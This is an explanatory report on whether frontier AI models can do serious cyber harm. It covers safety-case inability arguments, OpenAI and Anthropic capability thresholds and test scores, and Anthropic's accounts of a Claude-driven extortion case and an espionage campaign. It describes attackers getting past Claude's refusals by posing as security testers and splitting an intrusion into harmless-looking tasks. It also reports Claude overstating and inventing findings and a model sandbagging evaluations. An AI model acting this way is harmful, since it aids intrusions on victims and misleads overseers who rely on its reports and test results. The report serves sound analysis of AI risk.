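# Frontier AI and cyberattacks, 2025–2026: from claims of inability to observed misuse

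## What does it mean to claim that a model cannot do serious cyber harm?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write and run code, and the skill that lets them repair a program also lets them look for ways to break into one. Before releasing such a model, a company has to decide whether criminals or spies could do serious damage with it. Until 2025, companies usually concluded that they could not, because the models were not good enough at hacking. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, uses to judge dangerous abilities, said in April 2025 that even the company's most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, were not yet capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign in which its model had done most of the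 work. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model at the highest level of cyber capability the company defines.

### How a break-in works

A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone make the software do something it should not. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are different tasks, and testers often measure them separately.

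It matters who else knows about the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is publicly known and usually has a fix, but each affected machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs it.

In a hypothetical attack on a hospital, the attacker starts with reconnaissance, checking which of the hospital's machines are reachable over the internet, and finds a file server that is months behind on its updates. The attacker then uses an exploit for an N-day to get onto that server, a step called initial access. The server holds nothing of value except a password that works elsewhere, which the attacker uses to reach the patient database. This step is called lateral movement. The last step is data theft, in which the attacker copies the records out. Had the hospital kept the server up to date, the attacker would have needed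 a zero-day or some other way in, such as an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A target is "hardened" if its owners patch it, restrict access to it and watch it closely.

### The inability argument

Developers in aviation, nuclear power and some other dangerous industries write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

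An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case for an AI model. It holds that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm, even if someone tries to use it that way and no safeguard stops them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a version for hacking. They wanted to make explicit the reasoning that developers were already relying on, often without spelling it out. With their own example filled in, the argument goes like this:

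1. Evaluators name a harm. Here, a person with no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
2. They list the abilities that the harm requires. The model would have to raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, at discovering flaws or at exploiting them.
3. They choose proxy tests for those abilities. The template has two sets of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), contained hacking puzzles that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string.
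4. They set a pass mark, ideally by measuring how novices and apprentices do on the same puzzles with nothing but internet search, and then they run the model.
5. The model falls short of the mark. So it cannot give a novice the powers of an apprentice, and the developer judges the risk acceptable.

By this reasoning, evaluators can start with the harms that require the least ability instead of testing every conceivable attack. A model that cannot help with the easiest harms is unlikely to help with harder ones.

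Some tests measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it, by having people attempt the tasks with the model's help. These uplift experiments are expensive and hard to run well. In automated tests, the model does the work itself, usually inside an agent framework, which is software that gives it tools, splits the work into tasks and tracks progress. Automated tests matter because a skilled attacker could also build an agent framework and get more out of the model that way than by chatting with it.

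### Where the argument can break

Evaluators can only test for attacks they have thought of. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks, which do not, and they concede that it may be impossible to test for novel attacks in advance. For these, they propose monitoring the model after release and having a plan to take it offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm may occur before anyone notices it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product. A company also cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download. Nor can evaluators test for every conventional attack, because governments keep some methods secret.

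A claim of inability also depends on what counts as help. The worked example concerns a novice who becomes an apprentice. A test of skill would miss a professional who uses a model to run fifty break-ins in the time of one, because the professional is no more skilled than before. Goemans and colleagues left larger and more frequent attacks for later research, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they still called speculative. A year later, Anthropic reported a campaign whose operators had used the model to do most of the work.

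CTF puzzles are convenient because a computer can grade them by checking whether the flag was found, but real attacks may be harder or easier than the puzzles. If the puzzles are easier, a model that fails them would almost certainly fail in reality, so the inability argument stands, while a model that passes has shown rather little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, likewise says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that it has. If the puzzles are harder than real attacks, failing them does not show that a model is incapable of harm, because plenty of real targets are like the hospital with the neglected server. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer in a hurry to release has an incentive to pick tests that its model does badly on. The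 pass mark is also unreliable, because volunteers in a study do not have the motives of real attackers.

A low score may also mean only that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Better prompts, tools, an agent framework and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can raise scores dramatically. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with the best frameworks available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. Some attackers may have better material than the testers. For example, a state could fine-tune a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities.

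A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors catching it. Because the testers had asked for this, it isn't evidence that the model is inclined to sandbag. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of that time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but anyone who now infers inability from low scores needs a positive reason to rule it out.

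Even a result from good tests and thorough elicitation goes out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an AI system's abilities come to light after training and shift with prompts, fine-tuning and the software around the model. The same model may fail in the autumn and succeed in the spring because somebody has written a better agent framework. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their own sketch by requiring the argument to hold even after a year of expected gains from better prompting and frameworks. Once real gains exceed that buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The claim also does not carry over to the next model. When OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the threshold that requires safeguards, it added that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future.

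These doubts compound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a small fragment of the cyber template, with seven components that must all be true, and asked how sure one must be of each to be 95% sure of the whole. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each needs a confidence of about 99.3%. Someone 95% sure of each should be only about 70% sure of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues suspected that such high confidence in each component would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. They allowed that a different structure, with several separate lines of evidence for the same claim, might do better.

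They also had fifty copies of a small OpenAI model estimate how likely each of the template's known weaknesses was to be real. The estimates ranged from 62% to 73%, except for the possibility of a model scheming its way past fine-tuning, which was put at 19%. These estimates are hard to give much weight, but the multiplication does not depend on them.

### Thresholds, and the meaning of High and Critical

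In practice, developers usually base the inability argument on a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards. They argue that a model below the threshold doesn't need those safeguards because it is too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI first runs automated tests, using scores set beforehand to indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. Experts may then examine the model more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

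OpenAI has two such levels for cybersecurity. A model is at High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to do this is by automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened" targets. The other is by automating the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which are, roughly, flaws that an attacker could use. The reasoning is that skilled labour limits the number of attacks, so a model that supplies this labour could give attackers an advantage over defenders.

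The Critical level is much higher, and meeting either of two conditions is again enough to reach it. Under the first, a model with tools must be able to find zero-days of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems that are in real use, and write working exploits for them, with no human help. Under the second, it must be able to plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

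The two levels also differ in when the obligations begin. Before releasing a High model to outsiders, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse. Before large-scale use inside the company, it requires protections against the model itself misbehaving. It also requires strong security during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The April 2025 text adds that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security a Critical model needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would revise the framework, though it was still using these definitions of Critical in September 2026.

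A model below High can still be useful to criminals, so a company can truthfully say that its model has not reached High while someone is using it to steal from people. OpenAI based the levels on "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same wording for its two upper cyber tiers. A model in the bottom tier may still give material technical help to live operations that use known methods, such as coordinated campaigns against several organisations.

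A critic in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High level is vague and requires "automating", when models might enormously strengthen human hackers well before they automate anything. This seems right, and the template has the same gap about professionals. The critic was fairly relaxed about the consequences, reasoning that small-scale misuse would probably come first and that a company can withdraw a model it hosts itself.

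### Three claims that people confuse

In the strict sense, a claim of inability means that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI made this claim about its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex in the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests). The company called the model very capable in cybersecurity but below the High capability level. A single solid demonstration of the ability would refute such a claim. A refusal does not support it, because a model that declines to attempt a hacking task might still be able to do it. This is why OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse.

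"We cannot rule the ability out" is mostly a statement about the evidence. The developer can no longer defend the claim of inability, but has not shown that the model has the ability either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but would treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) took the same position on Astra and the Critical level in August 2026. This shifts the burden of proof, because the developer applies safeguards even though nobody has proved that the model needs them.

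The claim that "the model has the ability but safeguards hold" is no longer a claim of inability. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Low puzzle scores cannot support that argument. The Preparedness Framework lists evidence that can: the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it into complying, monitors catch misuse before it does too much damage, or only trustworthy people get access. An attacker who gets past all these safeguards refutes the claim, even if the model's abilities were already fully known.

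A developer can make different claims about the same model at different thresholds. Before Astra, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical, so it was relying on safeguards at the High threshold and on the model's inability at the Critical threshold.

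## What did developers conclude in mid-2025, and from which tests?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, after concluding that neither had "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cyber. In August OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below the company's High level for cyber capability. Google DeepMind took a similar view of its own models, although *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold. All three conclusions were claims of inability, based mostly on tests with hacking puzzles and simulated networks.

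### The attacks Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards at each level. The policy set no formal cyber threshold at any level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models says the company thought cyber needed "ongoing assessment" instead. The testers still used the labels ASL-3 and ASL-4 for two degrees of danger, but they didn't specify what score would put a model at either.

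At ASL-3, a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite attackers do far more at once. Anthropic worried that this might lead to more of the kinds of attack already known to cause economic catastrophe, either because low-level groups got help against poorly defended targets or because elite hackers could run many operations in parallel. It also worried that unskilled criminals might launch many more small attacks, none of them catastrophic alone. Anthropic estimated that an average attack on a large company causes millions or tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that the direct cost of all attacks is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

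That last range is an estimate of what cyberattacks already cost. Anthropic gave no figure for how much extra loss would count as catastrophic, though OpenAI's definition of severe harm does include a number.

At ASL-4, Anthropic feared that a model could let a state with few resources operate like the best government hacking groups. The company thought this would most likely happen through the model's expert or superhuman skill at finding new vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them.

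Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards focused on biology.

### What Opus 4 could do

Anthropic gave the models a code editor, a terminal and a machine loaded with standard hacking tools, and checked that refusals weren't dragging the scores down. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in thirty attempts. An easy challenge would take a person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours and a hard one much longer, though Anthropic called these estimates very rough. Opus 4 scored as follows:

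| Type of challenge | What the model had to do | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Break into web applications | 11/11 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 12/15 |
| Cryptography | Defeat flawed encryption | 4/7 | 2/6 | 2/9 | 8/22 |
| Binary exploitation | Take control of insecure programs on a server | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 5/9 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out how a compiled program functions and where it is weak | 3/5 | 0/2 | 1/1 | 4/8 |
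| Network | Explore and attack several connected machines | 1/1 | 1/3 | none set | 2/4 |

In total, Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. It also solved 22 of 39 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of competition puzzles, but these overlap with the challenges in the table, so they aren't extra evidence.

Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, ran the evaluation with Anthropic. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports the same 31 successes as Anthropic, but out of 48 challenges, while Anthropic's categories add up to 58. The success rate was therefore either 65% or 53%, depending on which total is right.

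Irregular found that Opus 4 formed hypotheses about a target and tested them, whereas the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had kept pursuing irrelevant attacks. But Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both often chose the right tool and then misread its output, and small setbacks could derail them. In one run, Sonnet 4 created a missing folder that its plan required, then abandoned the plan.

### The tests that mattered most

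Anthropic treated the network challenges and three larger simulated networks as its "key indicators for catastrophic risk" because they cover a whole attack, from reconnaissance to data theft. It used the web, cryptography and binary exploitation challenges mainly to assess lesser harms such as ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

Claude Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges. Anthropic had reported in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four it faced, so Opus 4 was the first Claude model to solve one unaided.

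The three larger networks were cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks) of 25 to 50 machines each. On these, the models used Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's decisions about how to attack into specific commands. Anthropic had developed it with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In their experiments on ten networks, none of six models completed an attack without the toolkit. With it, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. However, the researchers had built some of the tools with these networks in mind, and the networks had no active defences and contained only known vulnerabilities.

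Anthropic published no scores for Opus 4 on the ranges, the most realistic tests in the suite. It reported only that the model's results were "generally higher" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on all three, and it did not test Sonnet 4 on them. Anthropic had already reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole all the target data on two of the three ranges at least once in five attempts. At the time, it argued that this did not indicate immediate harm because the toolkit did not yet work outside these scenarios. That argument is reasonable, but it would no longer hold if someone built a better toolkit.

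In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reasoned that Opus 4 must have done very well if the older model passed two of the three ranges. He objected that Anthropic did not explain why the results still pointed to safety. More broadly, he criticized companies for publishing scores without saying which score would change their minds.

The card supports his claim. In February Anthropic had written that a model would need consistent success at binary exploitation, "particularly near 100% solve rate on Easy and Medium difficulties", before it could meaningfully assist in cyber operations. By May Anthropic had removed the reference to a near-100% solve rate. Opus 4 solved five of the seven easy and medium challenges, so it would not have met that standard anyway.

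A long attack across dozens of machines is a good test of whether a model can help with a major break-in, but a poor test of whether criminals could use it to launch many small attacks, which was one of Anthropic's ASL-3 scenarios. The web challenges test that scenario more directly, since Anthropic described web applications as the largest attack surface for large-scale cybercrime. Opus 4 solved all of the easy web challenges.

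Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right. Opus 4 failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and Irregular's account of the model losing its way is some evidence that it could not run a major operation alone. The US and UK governments' AI institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but the card does not include their findings. The published scores do not establish the conclusion unless the reader trusts Anthropic's judgment about where the threshold was.

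### What the Opus 4.1 update added

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with Claude Opus 4.1, classed the model as an incremental improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires full testing only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one tested, so the company ran a voluntary set of automated tests and only some of its cyber suite. It did not bring in human experts to probe the model or commission new government testing.

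The Opus 4.1 addendum reports only one cyber score, 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. In February Anthropic had said it did not regard Cybench as "load-bearing" for its cyber threat model. The addendum has no results for the network challenges or the ranges, so the case for Opus 4.1 rested on its similarity to Opus 4.

The older model's score of 16 out of 35 is also a little odd. In May, Opus 4 had solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, out of 40 in the collection. A set of 35 leaves out at most five of those 39, so Opus 4 should have kept at least 17 of its successes. The most likely explanation is that a model that rarely solves a challenge may solve it in one batch of thirty attempts but not in the next.

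### What OpenAI concluded about GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, concluded from three sets of tests that the GPT-5 series did not meet the High level for cyber. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had set a formal threshold for cyber capability.

The first test was a collection of more than 100 public CTF puzzles, from high-school to professional level. The main GPT-5 reasoning model did about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

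OpenAI also ran five cyber range scenarios, thirty times each. The main model solved none of them unaided, but it occasionally solved two of the easier ones when given a rough plan. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better, solving one easy scenario unaided in two of its thirty runs. With hints, it also became the first model to complete a harder scenario, a simulated online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts. If so, the larger model may have failed some runs because it stopped too soon, and an attacker could try to get it to continue. OpenAI judged even the smaller model's results too weak to establish significant risk, because the scenario it solved unaided did not require deep skill.

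Finally, Pattern Labs tested the main model, GPT-5, on its own challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give "limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker and met neither condition for High.

That same month OpenAI published two open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Its policy for such models is to do some of that training itself before judging the risk. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a version with extra training on CTF puzzles scored within three percentage points of o3 on one set of such puzzles. OpenAI judged these models to be below High as well.

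OpenAI warned, as usual, that GPT-5's scores were probably lower bounds. A week later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) gave evidence that they were. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which a company pays to have its own systems attacked so that it can fix the weaknesses. When XBOW replaced the mix of Claude and Gemini models in its agent framework with GPT-5, the pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On live targets from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to look for flaws, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as before in the same time.

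XBOW has a product to sell, and de Moor and Ziegler said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. Their result doesn't show that GPT-5 could attack hardened targets from start to finish. But GPT-5 had performed about as well as o3 in OpenAI's tests, while XBOW had got little out of o3 and found GPT-5 far better than anything it had used before. Because OpenAI's tests missed such a large difference, they are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

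Later results also suggest that GPT-5 was better than a middling hacker. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model came 25th in one of the year's hardest live competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. The competition still consisted of puzzles, so the result has the same limits as other puzzle-based tests. By November, a newer OpenAI model scored 76% on one CTF test, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

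### What thirty attempts can show

Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in thirty attempts, so a model can get credit for a challenge it usually fails. For example, if a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all thirty is 0.95^30, or about 21%. It therefore has about a 79% chance of getting credit for the challenge.

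"Solved" can cover very different levels of skill. On one multi-step web challenge, Irregular found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half. A model with a 1% success rate still has about a one-in-four chance of passing under the thirty-attempt rule. Anthropic noted that such a success may not help a novice, who needs the model to work without supervision, but could still help an expert.

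Failures are harder to interpret. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of thirty failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So after thirty failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 9.5% of the time. They can't say that it never succeeds, or even that it succeeds less than one time in twenty.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released shortly before GPT-5, failed one of the cyber range scenarios in all sixteen attempts in its original tests. When OpenAI ran the scenario thirty times for the GPT-5 system card, the agent solved it once. If its true success rate is one in thirty, it would fail all sixteen attempts 58% of the time.

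An attacker can make more than thirty attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, testers who try thirty times will see no success 97% of the time and will record a failure. An attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who tries three thousand times has a 95% chance. Attempts cost money, but far less than skilled people do, and for many criminals it hardly matters which victim they breach.

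The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. A model that misses a necessary idea on its first attempt may miss it on the thousandth too. A well-run company will also notice three thousand attempts to break into its systems, and Anthropic pointed out that real systems resist repeated intrusion. These objections are strongest when an attacker is set on one well-defended target, and much weaker when the attacker tries once on each of three thousand neglected servers, because the servers differ and each owner sees at most one attempt.

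### What the developers did not claim

Anthropic's conclusion was about catastrophe and OpenAI's was about a threshold tied to severe harm, but neither company said its models were useless to attackers.

Some of their statements suggested that the models would be useful. Anthropic wrote of the web challenges that models could provide "meaningful uplift even with moderate success rates", both to novices struggling with the output of scanning tools and to experts working on complicated attacks. Pattern Labs' phrase "limited assistance" also implied some help. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which Anthropic published that July, said that models were "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios", though they still had trouble sticking to long plans when something unexpected happened.

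Anthropic had also raised the possibility that skilled hackers would use a model to run many operations in parallel, perhaps inside a framework built by experts. The cyber ranges, the tests for which Anthropic gave no scores, came closest to measuring this. In November, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign.

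## What happened in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025?

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude to break into organisations, steal their data and blackmail them. Anthropic gives a GTG number to each threat actor (a person or group that carries out or prepares attacks) it tracks, and it called this one GTG-2002. Anthropic later used this case to explain how much further the espionage campaign had gone.

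### The extortion case of August 2025

The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer as well as write code. In about a month the operation hit at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through the networks and disguised malicious programs to evade security software.

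The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files instead of using ransomware. Claude used the stolen financial records to work out what each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes, mostly for $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, with deadlines of two or three days. The criminal had also given Claude Code a standing file of instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier (an automated filter) for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners.

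Anthropic has not been consistent about how much of the earlier operation the criminal directed. In August it wrote that the instruction file was only a guide and that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted by OODA Loop. In November, comparing the case with the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop", directing operations. Both descriptions could be true if the criminal was at the keyboard during each break-in but left many of the choices to Claude. But in describing the same case both ways, Anthropic is using words like "autonomous" rather loosely, so it is better to look at who did what at each step.

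### Detection and attribution

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on 13 November. According to its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but did not name the victims. Over ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

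Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but the report gives no evidence for this. Klein gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not disclose everything.

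Keeping office hours is weak evidence of who the attackers were, because it is easy to fake. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but the public cannot check it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry appears to draw on Anthropic's account, so it is not a second source. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used a weaker phrase for the campaign, "suspected state-sponsored".

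### The system the attackers built

The attackers first built an agent framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked. It gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude Code, tracked their progress and used the results to set the next jobs. Claude used its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software.

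Anthropic's account is unclear about whether Claude or ordinary software planned the attack. In one paragraph, Claude is the "orchestration system" that breaks the attack into tasks. In the next, Claude performs specific technical actions while separate "orchestration logic" tracks the state of the attack and moves it from phase to phase. Claude was running much of the operation if it did the planning, but if ordinary software did, people had made many of the decisions in advance when they wrote that software.

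The framework also helped hide the purpose of the work by giving Claude jobs that each looked harmless on their own, without the context of the whole operation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and presented the jobs as defensive testing, much as GTG-2002 had done a few months earlier. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, but by then the group had broken into several organisations.

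Claude mostly used common open-source tools that security professionals also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers' own contribution was to connect these tools to the model. In February, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its own Incalmo toolkit did not yet work outside the test scenarios, but by September an attacker had a toolkit that worked on real networks.

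### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. It says the model became more independent as the campaign went on, while people kept control of a few decisions.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets, started the framework and tricked Claude into taking part |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weak points | Gave the initial direction and reviewed the findings |
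| 3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Identified flaws, wrote exploits, tested them and reported the results | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
| 4. Stealing passwords and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tested where they worked and mapped the internal network | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
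| 6. Documentation | Recorded the systems found, passwords, stolen data and methods | Used the records to resume work and apparently passed access to other teams |

The report gives timings for two examples. In the first, from phase 3, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, researched it, wrote an exploit and tested whether it would work. A person read Claude's findings and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began to explore the internal network. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

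In the second example, from phase 5, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, found the most powerful accounts and downloaded the results. It also created a hidden account so that the attackers could come back. A person approved the final selection only after Claude had sorted the data and written a summary. The approval limited what the attackers took, but Claude had already done considerable harm to the victim.

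Claude's discovery of vulnerabilities may have been less impressive than it sounds. Claude found flaws in particular companies' systems, but Anthropic did not claim that any of them were zero-days. The group may have got in through well-known kinds of weakness that the victims had failed to fix. Claude still had to identify each weakness and write code to exploit it, which takes skill that many people have.

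### What "80–90%" measures

The most quoted figure in the report is its estimate that the attackers used AI to carry out 80–90% of "tactical operations". Anthropic based this estimate on the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Tactical operations are the technical steps of an attack, such as scanning, writing exploits and sorting data. People still made the strategic decisions about whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

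Other statements by the company apply the figure more broadly. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says that AI performed 80–90% "of the campaign". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath at a congressional hearing in December that AI did 80 to 90 percent of "the work that previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). His figure depends on a comparison with how people would have run the operation without AI, and Anthropic has not published one.

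The two worked examples also don't account for the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. In the first, two minutes of human time and four hours of model time would make the human share less than 1%, while ten minutes and one hour would make it about 14%. The second gives nearly the same range. Most combinations are well below 10%, so Anthropic's estimate must either include other human work or measure something besides time.

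The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. If four engineers spent a month on it, that would be about 640 hours, or about 21 hours for each of thirty targets, which is far more than the few minutes of review in the examples. But the attackers only had to build the framework once. If they used it on three hundred targets, the average would fall to about two hours each, so the omission matters less the more targets they attack.

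The estimate also does not cover anything the attackers did without Claude, because Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. If another team later read the stolen files or used the hidden accounts, the estimate would not include that work.

Klein said that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. If one operator replaced those ten, the saving in labour would be 90%, and if two did, it would be 80%. This agrees with the headline number, although both are Anthropic's estimates and may come from the same reasoning. Klein's comparison also shows that Anthropic thought the group could now do much more with the same staff. He said in the same interview that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic".

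Anthropic cited speed as part of its evidence that the model acted independently. Its post originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but on 14 November Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person to type. The full report treats this speed as proof that the model was autonomous, which goes too far, because an ordinary script can send requests just as fast without a model. Anthropic's better evidence was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than advising somebody at a keyboard.

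Anthropic estimated that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. In SecureWorld's news article *Anthropic* (2025), Klein gives examples of what they typed, such as "Yes, continue" and "Are you sure about that?" CyberScoop described the same arrangement as "constant human validation and review". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the label "partially autonomous", which is about right. Josh Brecheen, one of the congressmen who chaired the hearing, went further than Anthropic's account when he spoke of complex attacks with "little to no human interaction".

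### Claude's mistakes

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. So the operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of Claude's 80–90% share of the work was useful. That share presumably counts time spent pursuing a worthless password the same as time spent breaking into a ministry.

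Irregular had seen similar lapses in its tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that spring. In a test where the model works alone, such an error can end the run. The attackers had a person step in where an error would have serious consequences and let the model handle the rest. A low score on a test of the model alone was therefore a poor guide to what the model and a person could do together.

### Which Claude was it?

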